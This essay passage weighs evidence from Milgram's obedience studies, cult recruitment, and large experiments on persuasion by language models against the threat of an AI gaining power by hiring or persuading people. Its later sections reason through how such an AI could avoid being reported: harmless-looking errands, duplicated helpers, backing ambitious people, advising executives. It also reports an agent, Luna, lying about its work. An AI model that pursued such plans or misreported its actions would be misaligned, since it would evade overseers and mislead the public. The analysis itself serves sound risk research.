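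If people comply because refusing is awkward, far fewer should comply when the awkwardness is removed, and that is what happens. Roghanizad and Bohns had 45 people ask 450 strangers to complete the same short survey, using the same script, either in person or by email. Asking in person was 34 times as effective. So making a request small is not enough by itself to get people to agree, and how they are asked can matter enormously even when nobody's beliefs are at stake.

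### Milgram's obedience studies

In experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to do something much worse. He told them that they were helping to study learning, and that they should give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer. The switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The other man was an actor who received no shocks. In the version that Milgram published first, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. The share fell to about a fifth when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only one in 40 reached 450 volts when volunteers could choose the voltage themselves.

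Many of these men sweated, trembled and argued while they gave the shocks, and then they went home. On its face, they complied with an extreme request for less than an hour, and it didn't change how any of them lived.

The main dispute is over what the volunteers thought was happening. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful, and Gina Perry and colleagues found in a 2020 reanalysis that those who believed it were more likely to stop. Some of the volunteers who obeyed were therefore probably play-acting. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people carried on because they thought the research was worthwhile. In Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009, 70% of people were ready to go past 150 volts, but nobody continued after the bluntest instruction, that they had no other choice.

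If Haslam and Reicher are right, Milgram's volunteers had been open to a sort of persuasion, since they accepted that science justified what they were doing. But most of them would have held that belief when they arrived, so the experimenter didn't have to convert them, which is a large advantage over a missionary with a new messiah. Small requests, such as lending someone a phone, don't require any particular belief, so a person who is nearly impossible to convert can still agree to them. Conversion rates of 4% or 0.5% therefore don't show how often people comply with requests.

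### Whether small steps add up

Small requests could still lead to large ones. *Effects of Others' Requests*, from a psychology textbook, suggests that people who do a small favour come to feel somewhat more trusting of the person asking, or more committed to the cause, and so become more willing to give more. A recruiter could then turn a dinner guest into a full-time member without ever making a request much bigger than the last.

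The trouble is that people can leave at every step. If half of them agree to each request, and there are four requests, the share who get to the end is

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

or about 6%. To keep half of the people through four steps, a recruiter would need 84% to agree each time.

| Sequence | Share who continued at each step | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% |
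| Galanter's workshop guests | 29% came back after the weekend, 31% of those joined, 67% of those stayed a year | 6% |
| Milgram's first published version | About 98.6% at each of 30 switches, on average | 65% |

The workshops lost people as fast as this arithmetic would suggest. No single step looks like evidence of extraordinary resistance, and a series of fairly successful requests can produce a final figure of 6%.

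But the multiplication doesn't show whether the steps helped. Suppose each person's limit is fixed from the start. Half would come to dinner, a quarter would also give up a weekend, an eighth would stay for a week and a sixteenth would join. A recruiter who makes these requests in order will lose half the people each time and end up with about 6%, the same share as one who asks everybody to join on the first evening. The steps make a difference only if taking one makes a person more willing to take the next.

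The soap survey raised agreement to a two-hour visit from 22% to 53%, a rise of about 0.84 standard deviations in the threshold model. If the same lift applied to joining a church full-time, a request that 0.5% of people would otherwise accept would be accepted by about 4%. That is an eightfold increase, but about 96% would still refuse. The assumption is also generous, because the original effect is larger than any researchers have found since, and the step from a free dinner to an arranged marriage is far larger than the step from a few questions about soap to a two-hour visit.

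People were far more likely to keep going in Milgram's sequence than in the church's. Nobody in that version stopped before 300 volts, the twentieth switch. The steps were tiny and came within moments of one another, and a man in a lab coat was in the room throughout. Workshop guests could go home between stages, sleep on it and talk to their families. It is hard to say how much of Milgram's result is due to the steps themselves, because he never asked people to begin at 450 volts.

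Very many people took the first step in TM and the later Blessings, but hardly any of them took another. Neither movement pressed most of its casual participants to go further, so this is weak evidence against the idea that small commitments grow, though it does suggest that they seldom grow by themselves. A church that depends on its members' full-time labour can use only the people who remain after the last step, whereas anyone who needs just a signature or a short errand can stop after the first, when half the people remain.

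## What experiments on AI persuasion have measured

The church hosts, missionaries, telephone researchers and Milgram's experimenter were all human, so their results can't show whether a different kind of persuader would do better with the same request. Researchers now test this with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the large experiments measure attitudes and some measure small actions, but none includes a request that people change how they live.

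### Single messages and an apparent ceiling

An early large test, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), seemed to support a persuasion ceiling. The researchers had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 short messages on ten American political issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults how far they agreed with a policy, either after reading a message or, in the control group, without reading one. The experiment measured attitudes once, immediately after any message was read.

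The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a message from a model of average size shifted people's views by 5.8 percentage points. By the preprint's formula, doubling the model's size added only about 0.9 points more. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

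A logarithmic curve like this one has diminishing returns but no ceiling, because each doubling of model size adds the same number of points. Another five points would need a model about 50 times larger, which would be expensive but possible. The argument for a ceiling came from a separate finding that larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and argued for the side they had been given. The best models already did this every time, so making them larger could not improve it. Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling at about 12 points, but warned that it could be higher for models trained specifically to persuade.

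### Letting people answer back

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues next tested conversation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 people in the UK each chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, so this study, too, measured attitudes.

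A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. Model size again mattered less than one might expect. The team estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart.

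The team also tried to make models more persuasive. In their best method, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint of the study, this raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o.

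Telling a model to use facts and evidence also worked, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation tended to persuade more, but many of those claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect.

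The team estimated that a model with every advantage at once would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Both figures are well above the 12-point ceiling, but that ceiling applied to single messages, and the two studies took place in different countries. A month after one set of conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first compared chatbots with short video advertisements, which campaigns already use. An advertisement raised the share of people in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement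 with a blank page, so the paper compared the chatbots' effect of 13.6 points with an adjusted 5.9 points for the advertisement, based on an earlier study. In the second experiment, which included no advertisement, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All these figures are shares of people who came to support a position, so they are not on the same scale as the 12-point ceiling. People also spent more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements they were compared against. The advertisements ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The study also casts some doubt on the importance of facts. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and across all the models the instruction made no clear difference.

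### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made a fairer comparison, giving skilled humans the same audience and the same kind of conversation as the AI. Across 18,978 conversations, the humans and AIs talked with 6,923 people they tried to persuade. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age, in typed conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

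The human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

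| Persuader | Shift in attitude, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI held to the debaters' speed and message length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

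Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement of about one point could be due to chance. The most persuasive individual, one of the coached debaters, achieved an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

The last row suggests why. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the claims explain much of the lead. That is plausible, but the restriction reduced words, speed and claims together, so the experiment shows that quantity mattered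 but can't separate the effect of the claims from that of the extra words or speed.

The software also slowed the humans down, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser can talk much faster than anyone can type, so the AI's lead might well be smaller in spoken conversation.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a human canvasser. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. In the paper's first version, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2p and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p, a lead of 10.8p for the AI. In the current version, the lead is 14.7p.

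In September 2026, months after the conversations, the team contacted all the participants again. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had also faded substantially. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 to divide, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Signing a petition and answering a quiz

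Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied another small action among 14,779 British adults. After chatting for about seven minutes, people could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. A persuasive chat raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat in the first study, and by 19.7 points in the second.

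In the threshold model, a 19.7-point rise in signing requires willingness to sign to increase by at least half a standard deviation, whatever share of people would have signed anyway. Yet the same conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. Willingness and support are different quantities, so the two numbers needn't match, but the gap suggests that many people signed without changing their minds much.

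Other results from the study are consistent with this. The AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, and changed attitudes mostly among those who didn't. Telling the model to inform people about the issue was one of the best ways to change attitudes and the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it won. But they compared only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

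*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion through a small action, choosing an answer in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a partner, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for one of two options. They chose the option their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human.

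Claude's influence weakened over the ten questions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. It had been told to mislead them on about half the questions, so their growing caution was sensible and fits Mercier's argument that people check who is worth listening to. A recruiter who needs someone's trust for months gives that person far more time to find out whether the recruiter is reliable.

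### Whether human experts mark the ceiling

In the debating experiment, members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, the tournament's best performers by 7.2, champion debaters by 8.3 and coached champions by 9.7. The AI moved similar people by about 14. So 10 points was roughly the most that a human could achieve by typing, and listeners could still move further. Without the AI result, a reader could reasonably have concluded that more skill would add little, and that people would not shift by much more than 10 points in a conversation of that kind.

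This weakens one argument for the strong form of the resistance reading, namely that the Unification Church's hosts, who were practised recruiters with a whole weekend to work in, did as well as anybody could have. A persuader with different abilities may reach a level of persuasion that no available expert can.

The slowed-down AI and the coached debaters were very different persuaders but got almost exactly the same result, which does favour resistance. Perhaps the same amount of argument moves people equally far, whoever supplies it. Any such limit on persuasion would depend on how much people are willing to read or hear, and the workshop guests were willing to sit through two days of lectures.

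None of these experiments tests conversion, because moving a slider or signing a petition requires little or no commitment. Most of the attitude change also faded within months, whereas Barker was still counting members after two years. Even if the petition study's effect of half a standard deviation carried over to a request to give up one's career, it would bring few people over a threshold as high as full-time membership.

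The human persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts, and new religious movements found most of their recruits through such people.

### Conspiracy theories

Belief in a conspiracy theory is more like religious commitment than a view on the pension age is, because people may hold it for years despite arguments from everyone around them. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which people discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a durable fall in reported belief across a wide range of theories, from faked moon landings to vaccine plots. In 2026 Costello and others reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories,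 so the earlier result probably did not depend entirely on the AI arguing for something true.

These results are evidence that argument can change entrenched beliefs. But the experiments measured what people said they believed, and someone can change their mind about the moon landings without disrupting the rest of their life. A much better comparison with joining or leaving a church would be someone who met all their friends through a conspiracy group and would risk losing them by giving up the theory.

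### Delusion and attachment among chatbot users

A few people do change drastically while using chatbots. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* presents ChatGPT users' own accounts of their delusions, which can develop when a chatbot encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced such beliefs. Everyone in that analysis was already delusional, so it can describe what happened to these users but not how often it happens. Research that interviewed only former cult members has the same weakness.

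OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of all ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that number, the two groups would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

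Hundreds of millions of people talked to a fluent, patient chatbot every week, and very few showed signs of losing their grip on reality or becoming unusually attached to the chatbot. No group had recruited these users or set conditions for joining, so selection by groups can't explain why deep change was rare among them. At first sight, the low rates favour the resistance explanation.

However, most of those people were asking for help with ordinary tasks, and the chatbot was not trying to convert them. OpenAI was training it to avoid affirming delusions and to encourage relationships with other people. The rarity of delusions among these users therefore doesn't show that they resisted persuasion. Where a delusion did grow, the chatbot had often gone along with the user's own idea, which is a different process from persuading someone to adopt a stranger's.

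The percentages are also uncertain. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Because these episodes are so rare, even a low rate of false positives could account for most of the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The weekly figure also leaves out people whose episodes happened in other weeks, so the share of people who ever have one could be considerably higher.

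Many of the people affected may have been vulnerable before they used ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are psychotic or manic in a given week, and some of them will use it. OpenAI published no matching figure for similar people who don't use chatbots, so we can't tell from its count how many cases the chatbot caused, made worse or merely recorded. OpenAI also looks for signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which sounds much like what strict movements ask of their members. But a person who had already lost touch with their friends might show many of the same signs.

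Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports on a review of health records at one large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The chatbots may have helped to bring the illness on, or people who are becoming ill, and have no diagnosis or treatment yet, may be especially likely to take their strange new ideas to a chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without heavy chatbot use, starting before any of them became ill.

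## Whether an AI that needs only modest help would meet either limit

People who worry about advanced AI often imagine a system pursuing a goal its developers never intended. It would have no body, so it would need people for most things done away from a computer. In February 2026, Semafor reported on a website where AI agents can hire humans and mentioned a long-standing warning from safety activists that an AI could be dangerous simply by paying people to work for it.

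Hardly any of that work would require converting anyone. A courier doesn't have to share the sender's beliefs, or even know what they are. Low conversion rates are therefore reassuring about such an AI only if whatever keeps them low also stops people from doing small tasks, such as errands, that take an hour or two and don't change their lives.

### How persuasive an AI could become

Most of the argument about AI persuasion has concerned much bigger demands than modest help. The blogger nostalgebraist thought an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that anyone could found cults better than the best historical leaders or create a "super-cult" that would attract people who would normally never join one. Bryan Caplan, who also doubted that there were many potential suicide attackers, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would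 make him kill himself.

Other sceptics put the limit higher, at about the level of a charismatic leader who could tailor an appeal to each of a great many people. They argue that intelligence can't make up for everything else a persuader lacks. A chess program far stronger than any human would still lose if it had to start with half its pieces, and an AI that can only send text starts without the status, company and shared history that people use to win each other over.

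The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave nostalgebraist two replies. First, he thought that anyone who claims a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value seen so far has the burden of proof. An ancient Athenian might have supposed that nothing gets much colder than an Athenian winter. Physicists know the real limit on cold from theory and careful experiments, and Alexander had seen nothing similar for persuasion. Second, he denied that Hubbard was the most successful example. He argued that people stop calling someone a cult leader once the following is large enough, and he pointed to Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members, and to Muhammad, whom he credited with a genius for building movements rather than with manipulation.

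The first reply is better. Champion debaters also looked close to a limit until an AI changed similar people's views more than they had, though the lack of a known limit doesn't show that the real one is far away. The second reply treats the size of a following as a measure of persuasion, but Hitler had a police force for most of his time as a national leader, and religions grow through births and conquest as well as preaching. Sceptics add that such leaders owed much of their success to the circumstances of their time, so the same person might have attracted few followers twenty years earlier.

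The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not have to be much more persuasive than the best humans, because humans have already taken over countries. The AI could help several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. It might also need to win over only a few people in the right positions, such as the head of an AI company.

The two sides have little to disagree about if an AI needs only modest help. Nostalgebraist's limit concerns devotion, and Caplan's concerns an extreme act. An AI no more persuasive than a decent fundraiser could get a great many people to do small things while staying well within both limits.

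### Reasons to turn people away

The selectivity reading also raises the possibility that an AI would choose to have few helpers, as a strict church might choose to have few members. Iannaccone's reason for that choice was that free-riders reduce the value of what members produce for one another. This matters little if the helpers run separate errands, because one courier's laziness doesn't stop another's parcel from arriving. It would matter if they had to work as a team. One commenter on the forum post imagines several talented people who become attached to the same AI and trust each other because of it. Half-hearted members would harm a group like that much as they harm a congregation.

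Another reason to filter is that following up takes effort. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this to explain why so many email scammers mention Nigeria. In an online catalogue of scam emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. By then the word "Nigeria" was enough to make most readers suspicious, and Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this helped the scammer.

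In his model, a share *d* of the population is viable, meaning that these people would eventually pay. Each of them brings the scammer a net gain *G*. Corresponding with anyone else wastes effort worth *C*. If the scammer pursues a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of the others, the average return per person in the population is

*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

Pursuing everybody makes both *t* and *f* equal to 1, and this is profitable only if

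*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

In an invented example, a successful fraud nets £1,000, one person in 1,000 is viable, and each wasted correspondence takes £20 of the scammer's time. If he corresponded with everyone, he would lose about £19 a head. To break even, he needs a filter that makes viable people about twenty times as common, so that they are at least one in 51 of his correspondents. An absurd email does this at almost no cost, because the people who would have backed out later never reply. A more believable email would bring in more victims, but also so many time-wasters that the scammer would earn less.

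Filtering can exclude most viable people. Herley gives the example of a scammer whose gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure, and who can pick the viable person out of a random pair 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, he profits most by pursuing 82% of the viable people. If one in 100 is viable, he profits most by pursuing only 34% of them. Making viable people ten times rarer therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of nearly 24.

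If a language model handled the correspondence, the wasted part might cost 50p instead of £20. Corresponding with everybody would then make a profit of about 50p per person, and the scammer would no longer need an email that puts people off. Herley says that when a failed attempt costs nothing, "there's little point in restraint", and he gives ordinary spam as an example. The scammer would start to pursue the people whom the absurd email used to put off. If Herley's explanation is right, the low response to Nigerian emails is a poor guide to how many people a better and cheaper correspondent could deceive.

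Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian ones might come from beginners who hardly ever earn anything, while a few more plausible emails bring in most of the money. In that case Herley chose a bad example of a filter, but his arithmetic about the cost of following up would still hold.

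The risk of betrayal is harder for an AI to escape. Herley assumed that scammers run a negligible risk of being caught, which is reasonable for a distant stranger with a throwaway email address. But if a request is secret or alarming, every approach carries a risk, even when conversation is free. If one person in 1,000 would report it, and a report would do damage equivalent to £100,000, each approach has an expected cost of £100, five times what the human scammer was spending on a wasted correspondence. In *The Market for Martyrs*, Iannaccone gave much the same reason for terrorist groups to be choosy.

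### How fast the risk of exposure grows

Suppose that 1% of the people an AI approaches agree to help, that 0.1% report the approach, and that each person decides independently. If the AI approaches *n* people, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.999ⁿ.

| People approached | Expected helpers | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005% |

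At 10,000 approaches the chance of staying hidden is about one in 22,000. If a single report ended the whole project, the expected number of useful helpers would be

0.01 × *n* × 0.999ⁿ

This peaks at 3.7 helpers, at about 1,000 approaches, and is almost zero at 10,000. The maximum depends only on the ratio between the people who agree and the people who report, so doubling both rates would not raise it. An AI's most obvious advantage over a human recruiter is that it can talk to huge numbers of people at once, but this doesn't help past about 1,000 approaches.

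The AI would do better if it could tell in advance who was likely to agree and unlikely to report the request. Herley's paper suggests why this is difficult. A scammer learns to recognise viable targets from earlier victims, and when viable targets are rare, he has few victims to learn from. Someone with a secret request also risks being exposed by each failed attempt.

These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse for the AI. Many reports are never acted on. If the authorities or the AI's developer acted on only one report in 100, an AI could approach 10,000 people and still have a 90% chance of avoiding any consequences. But people who agree to help may talk later. If each helper has a 5% chance of telling someone who would act on it, the chance that they all keep quiet is 60% with ten helpers and 0.6% with 100. The developer may also be able to read the conversations,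 and could then find out even if nobody talks.

A harmless-looking request avoids nearly all of this. If an AI pays someone to photograph a shopfront, that person has nothing to report and may not wonder why anybody wants the picture.

### What each reading implies

| | Modest request, such as a signature or a paid errand | Deep demand, such as lasting devotion or a serious crime |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance reading | Little protection, because nobody has to change their mind | Strong protection against any persuader, if there is a persuasion ceiling |
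| Selectivity reading | Little protection, because there is no heavy demand to put people off | Protection for as long as the demand stays heavy and people can see it |

Both explanations lead to the same conclusion about modest requests, and experiments on compliance support it. An AI that can only write to people can't rely on the awkwardness of refusing someone face to face, so even its modest requests would often fail. But an AI with a harmless request can tolerate a great many refusals.

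If an AI demands a lot of people, it matters which explanation is right. If few people joined cults mainly because the cults demanded so much, an AI could do better by asking for less, or by hiding what it was asking for, as the Unification Church partly did.

A quick task can still be a large request if it is risky, so ten minutes' work that could send someone to prison belongs in the right-hand column. It might not require conversion, but few people would do it, and some who refused would tell the police.

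### AI agents that already hire people

An AI with a budget could pay people to help it instead of persuading them, provided that they were willing to work for it. An office cleaner doesn't need to believe in the company's mission, and people often take jobs from employers they know little about.

People seem very willing to do paid tasks for AI agents. RentAHuman, the website in Semafor's report, opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. One advertisement offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

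Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on RentAHuman on 20 February and found 303. The site's homepage showed 12,049 at the time, which was exactly the number of workers those listings had room for, since one listing could ask for hundreds of people. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job advertisements, which makes the market sound bigger than it was, probably came from the same kind of count. The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, an average of 168 each, for a median payment of $25. Requesters had filled few of the places, and a reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

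It is much less clear how many of the employers were AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had come in through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. By the end of May the site had more listings, but still few that were openly from agents. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and judged 779 to be real tasks. Of those, 676 were labelled as coming from a human and only 72 as coming from an agent or bot, under just 20 names. The labels are unreliable, since in February nearly every listing was marked as human, including all those that came through the software channels. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks, and two rival sites were almost empty. The market had plenty of workers but too few AI employers with real work to offer.

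YeckehZaare focused mainly on how workers had to prove that they had finished. An employer who can't look at the result has to ask for evidence. Of the 779 tasks, 37% required a photograph, 31% required proof of identity and 19% involved repeated checks. Listings with an agent or bot label were more likely than the others to ask for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%), though YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. These requirements make a small job more demanding. Someone willing to count pigeons for an hour may not want to send a stranger their identity documents first. Employers also face a new kind of free-rider, the worker who takes the money without doing the count.

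AI agents have also filled ordinary jobs. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for it. At the company's café, the agent in charge advertised for a barista, read the résumés, interviewed candidates by telephone and made job offers on its own. Nobody had to be converted to accept a full-time job, though it takes far more of a person's time than any request in the compliance experiments.

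However, Andon Labs itself employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay, so candidates were accepting a normal job with a legal employer. Luna was not an especially good manager either. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, Luna lied about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. On the website of their investor, Y Combinator, RentAHuman's founders also describe an AI-managed laundromat but give no results.

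In all these cases, people had set the agents up to hire, and the agents did what their operators wanted. The cases are good evidence that people will work for an AI that pays them, but not that an AI has gained power over anyone through such payments.

### From errands to leverage

Small tasks can add up to something that none of the workers would have agreed to. A review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), recommends that sites like RentAHuman screen for combinations of harmless-looking steps as well as for single tasks that look bad. This is hard because a site can check only the tasks posted there, and an AI could post the others elsewhere.

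It is tempting to think that unreliable helpers would ruin any long plan. If a plan needs 20 errands and each helper has a 90% chance of doing the job properly, all 20 succeed with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

But if the AI pays two people to do each errand separately, at least one of them succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole plan has about an 82% chance of working. At RentAHuman's median price, the second set of helpers costs another $500. Unreliability is therefore a weak obstacle when the tasks are cheap and look innocent, but a much stronger one when they look suspicious, because every extra helper might tell someone.

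The larger obstacle is that the most important actions are seldom errands that anyone could run. Ten thousand people who will each deliver a parcel can't pass a law or approve the release of a new AI model, because institutions reserve such decisions for particular people and often need several of them to agree. Paying for ten thousand errands at $25 each would cost only $250,000, which many companies could easily afford, but paying an official for a decision is bribery, and asking for that is no longer a modest request.

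So leverage depends more on who helps than on how many do. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Lyndon Johnson became powerful in the US Senate of the 1950s largely by working out what other senators wanted and arranging trades between them. He needed only their compliance. Many didn't admire him, but each got a better committee seat or some votes for a bill, and they all came to need him. But he was dealing with fewer than a hundred people, all of whom already had power, and he led his party there.

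The case in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is strongest where the AI needs only modest help. A chief executive who takes an AI's advice about a supplier, or lets it draft a security policy, is granting a modest request, and the consequences could be large. Nobody would report it, because asking an AI for advice is normal. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also describes an executive who becomes the AI's proxy, which would be a conversion. Evidence that a few chatbot users have become delusional doesn't show that an AI could convert a person of its choosing, but the argument about ordinary reliance on advice doesn't assume that it could. Governments and companies have long depended on human experts with biases, and have coped, though not always well. They have less experience with a single adviser that thousands of organisations consult at the same time, and whose errors or aims might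 be the same in all of them.

The author describes a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". People notice when somebody is gaining influence, and they adapt and push back, whereas a computer doesn't notice that it is being hacked. The author replies that revolutionaries and dictators have overcome such resistance. These examples have the same weakness as interviews with cult members, because they include only people who succeeded. The author accepts that most ambitious people fail, and suggests that an AI could back many of them at once. If the AI's part had to stay secret, the reporting arithmetic would apply, and each extra candidate would add to the risk of exposure. If the candidates used it openly, as a politician might use any campaign software, there would be nothing to expose. But their rivals could use similar software, which would cancel out much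 of the advantage.

Pushback also requires somebody to act. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on RentAHuman's listings. The rules flagged 52 of them as possible abuse, with one false alarm, so basic protection was easy to provide. The site had no such screening in February, two weeks after it opened to the public.

Another commenter on the post asks what an AI would do with its influence if it still couldn't run the world without people. It would need electricity, chips and repairs for years, so a very large number of workers would have to keep cooperating. They wouldn't have to believe in anything, since most people already work for wages. But if they found out what they were working for and objected to it, they could stop, and power station staff would have that chance every day, unlike someone who delivers a single parcel.
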